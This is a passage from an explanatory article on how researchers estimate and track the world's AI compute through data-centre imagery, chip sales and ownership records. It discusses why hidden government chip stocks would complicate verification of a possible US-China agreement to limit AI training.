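The method can also produce large errors. At a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For a site estimated at 237 megawatts, that range is about 170 to 330 megawatts.

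On 6 November 2026 the database covered an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 78 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States. They acknowledge that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together be significant. Permits are also harder to find in some countries than in others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that satellite images are useful partly because observers cannot rely on permits and company statements alone.

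### What $9 billion would build

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going on servers and networks and $12 billion on the building, land and utilities. If the American spy agencies spent their whole $9 billion request at that rate, they would get:

9 ÷ 38 = 0.237 gigawatts, or 237 megawatts of IT power

The whole facility would need about 300 megawatts. The agencies could run about 1,730 Grace Blackwell cabinets, at 120 kilowatts each plus the 14 per cent that Epoch's method adds for other computing equipment. These cabinets would hold 125,000 processors, equivalent to about 284,000 H100s, which is close to the estimate based on an assumed price per processor.

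The Google site in Omaha also has 237 megawatts of IT power and an estimated cost of $9.0 billion. The researchers calculate cost from power, so the matching cost is not independent evidence. The Omaha site has less computing power, 199,000 H100-equivalents, probably because many of its chips are older. If the agencies spent their $9 billion on a single site, it would be about as conspicuous as one that a private research group has already found and measured.

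Such a site would not be among the largest. Epoch AI estimates the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 147 megawatts, so the agencies' chips would fill about two of those buildings. They would need less than a third of the power of a one-gigawatt site. But the request covers several agencies, which may spread the money over several smaller facilities.

A large cloud company could also supply this much computing power without building anything. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which around 16 million were operating. Five American companies together owned 71 per cent of the total sold, an average of about 2.8 million each. The agencies' 284,000 would be about a tenth of that average. If one of these companies set aside that many, satellite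 images would show no new data centre. But the company would have to take the chips from paying customers, and secret work would still need separate sites.

### Following chips to their owners

Observers can also start from chip sales instead of buildings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership describes how researchers estimate the number of chips each manufacturer has sold, mostly from its revenue and average prices, and then divide them among owners. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how much of that comes from each customer, and the researchers check those figures against the customers' reported capital spending. For 2025 the researchers attributed 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, about 13 per cent to Meta, and about 9 per cent each to Amazon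 and Google.

The method works less well for smaller buyers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a "significant minority" of the world's AI compute falls under "Other", which Epoch AI cannot fully break down. The ownership estimates also do not explicitly include chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) separately estimates that these amounted to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

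In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the ownership data to set a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, they find 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown buyers. They expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

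That limit applies only to chips whose owners are unknown. Amazon would count as the known owner of every chip in its classified cloud, even if a spy agency used them all. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a newer effort, from September 2026, to estimate who uses the chips. The effort covers five AI developers and depends heavily on their power disclosures and on financial filings, and intelligence agencies do not publish comparable figures.

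### Searching for undeclared compute

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions. Under an agreement to limit AI, governments would have to verify what happens in the data centres they know about, and also that they know about every large one. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail, especially if better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

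They conclude that observers can find most sites of 10 megawatts or more, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large chillers but may occupy only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. A 1-megawatt site uses cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's.

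The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but the sample included only four smaller ones, all of which it missed. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

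One analysis suggests that observers could not rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. This is a judgement rather than a calculated probability, and the analysis says that the effects of concealment need more research.

Using several independent methods improves the odds. Suppose satellite images have a 50 per cent chance of revealing a particular site, power records 40 per cent, and human sources 30 per cent. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is:

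1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.79, or 79 per cent

These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. A government that keeps its site out of the power records will probably also choose its staff carefully, so the true figure would be lower.

False alarms are also a problem. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres large enough for 1,000 H100s. If a test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 sites, inspectors would have to visit 300 innocent ones. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection methods raise false alarms. Power data may be more useful once inspectors know where a site is. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that detailed power readings can reveal training at a data centre whose operator has declared only inference.

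### Why an agreement needs a starting count

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit AI training until developers can avoid catastrophic risks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The agreement would prohibit training with more than 10²⁴ operations, about three times as many as training GPT-3 took, and would monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. The program that searches satellite images becomes unreliable for clusters smaller than about 10,000 H100s, more than 600 times that size. Inspectors would therefore have to learn about most clusters from their owners and from sales records.

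Once inspectors have a list of chips, checking it is fairly easy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspections in which inspectors pick serial numbers at random and the operator has to produce the matching chips. If a share *d* of the listed chips is missing and the inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of noticing is:

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is gone. But if the owner never declared a chip, its serial number is not on the list and no sample will include it. The inspectors therefore depend on the starting count being accurate.

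A small error in that count could let a government hide a lot of computing power. One per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000, about as many as Google has in Omaha. At peak speed, 200,000 H100s would take 83 minutes to reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations, and about a month to do as much computation as was used to train Grok 4. At half that speed, a hidden project could still train a leading 2025 model in two months.

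The uncertainty in current estimates is well over 1 per cent. The range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million, or 6.5 per cent of the total. Another four million H100-equivalents had been sold but were probably not yet operating, and chips in storage don't give off the heat that satellite searches rely on.

The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, so a persistent 1 per cent gap would grow from 200,000 chips to 400,000 over that period. Close tracking of new chips would stop this growth, but it would not find the original 200,000. Those chips would also become more useful as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, 200,000 hidden chips could do in a year's time what would take 600,000 today.

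Secret government purchases make the problem worse. If American spy agencies spent their $9 billion on chips and left them off the list, the United States alone would have hidden more than 1 per cent of the world's 2025 total. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns that governments may refuse to open military data centres to foreign inspectors, and may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. Even a government with no secret chips would have to convince its rivals that its closed military sites held none.

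### One supply chain or two?

Counting chips at the factory is easier than searching for them later. Barnett calls the concentration of the chip industry a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip before it left for a data centre. If a government broke the agreement, the others could stop supplying it. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

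Critics say export controls encourage China to build its own supply chain. China could then make chips without foreign machines or memory, and other governments could neither count those chips nor cut off the supply. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the AI Diffusion Rule was partly meant to lock other countries into American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. But the rule also gave China more reason to expand its chip production quickly.

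Supporters of the controls reply that the second supply chain is still years away and that withholding chipmaking machines delays it. CFR argues that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter controls on chipmaking machines to give the United States more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI systems that do AI research.

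This reply is convincing about the next few years, but the inspection tools may not be ready in time. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters that count a chip's operations would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, the meters would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034, several years after China might be making chips on a large scale.

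An agreement would still be possible if China had a second chip supply chain. Chinese chip factories are also large and few, and any serious agreement would need China's consent anyway. However, the United States could no longer punish a violation by withholding supplies, and inspectors could count Chinese chips only if China let them into its factories.

Export controls also have a more immediate drawback for verification. Legal chip sales to Chinese companies leave records, which smugglers try to avoid. Barnett supports stronger action against smuggling for this reason, but he also wants smaller buyers to rent computing power rather than own chips, since large cloud data centres are easier to track. The American rule of November 2026 makes renting harder for Chinese companies, because it restricts their access to rented chips in places where American officials can more easily find the chips.

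### What the United States and China have discussed

On AI, the May 2026 talks and the Shenzhen meeting that November produced only a promise to cooperate more and Trump's plan for "joint guardrails", which he did not explain. This is far from an agreement under which either country would count the other's data centres.

Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed close monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept similar monitoring for AI, but thinks they might if they came to believe that the alternative was catastrophe.

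Some advocates want to inspect people's work as well as their chips. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians*, an article on the LessWrong forum, proposes that the United States and China send human auditors into each other's leading AI laboratories. It argues that the auditors would have plenty to examine because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. This could work well at a known laboratory, but auditors would first have to find out that a secret one existed. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.

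As an earlier step, he suggests that the two countries exchange the locations of their major data centres and updates on what their AI systems can do. The United States would reveal little by listing Google's site in Omaha, which anyone can already look up, but listing its classified data centres would show China how much computing power American spy agencies have.
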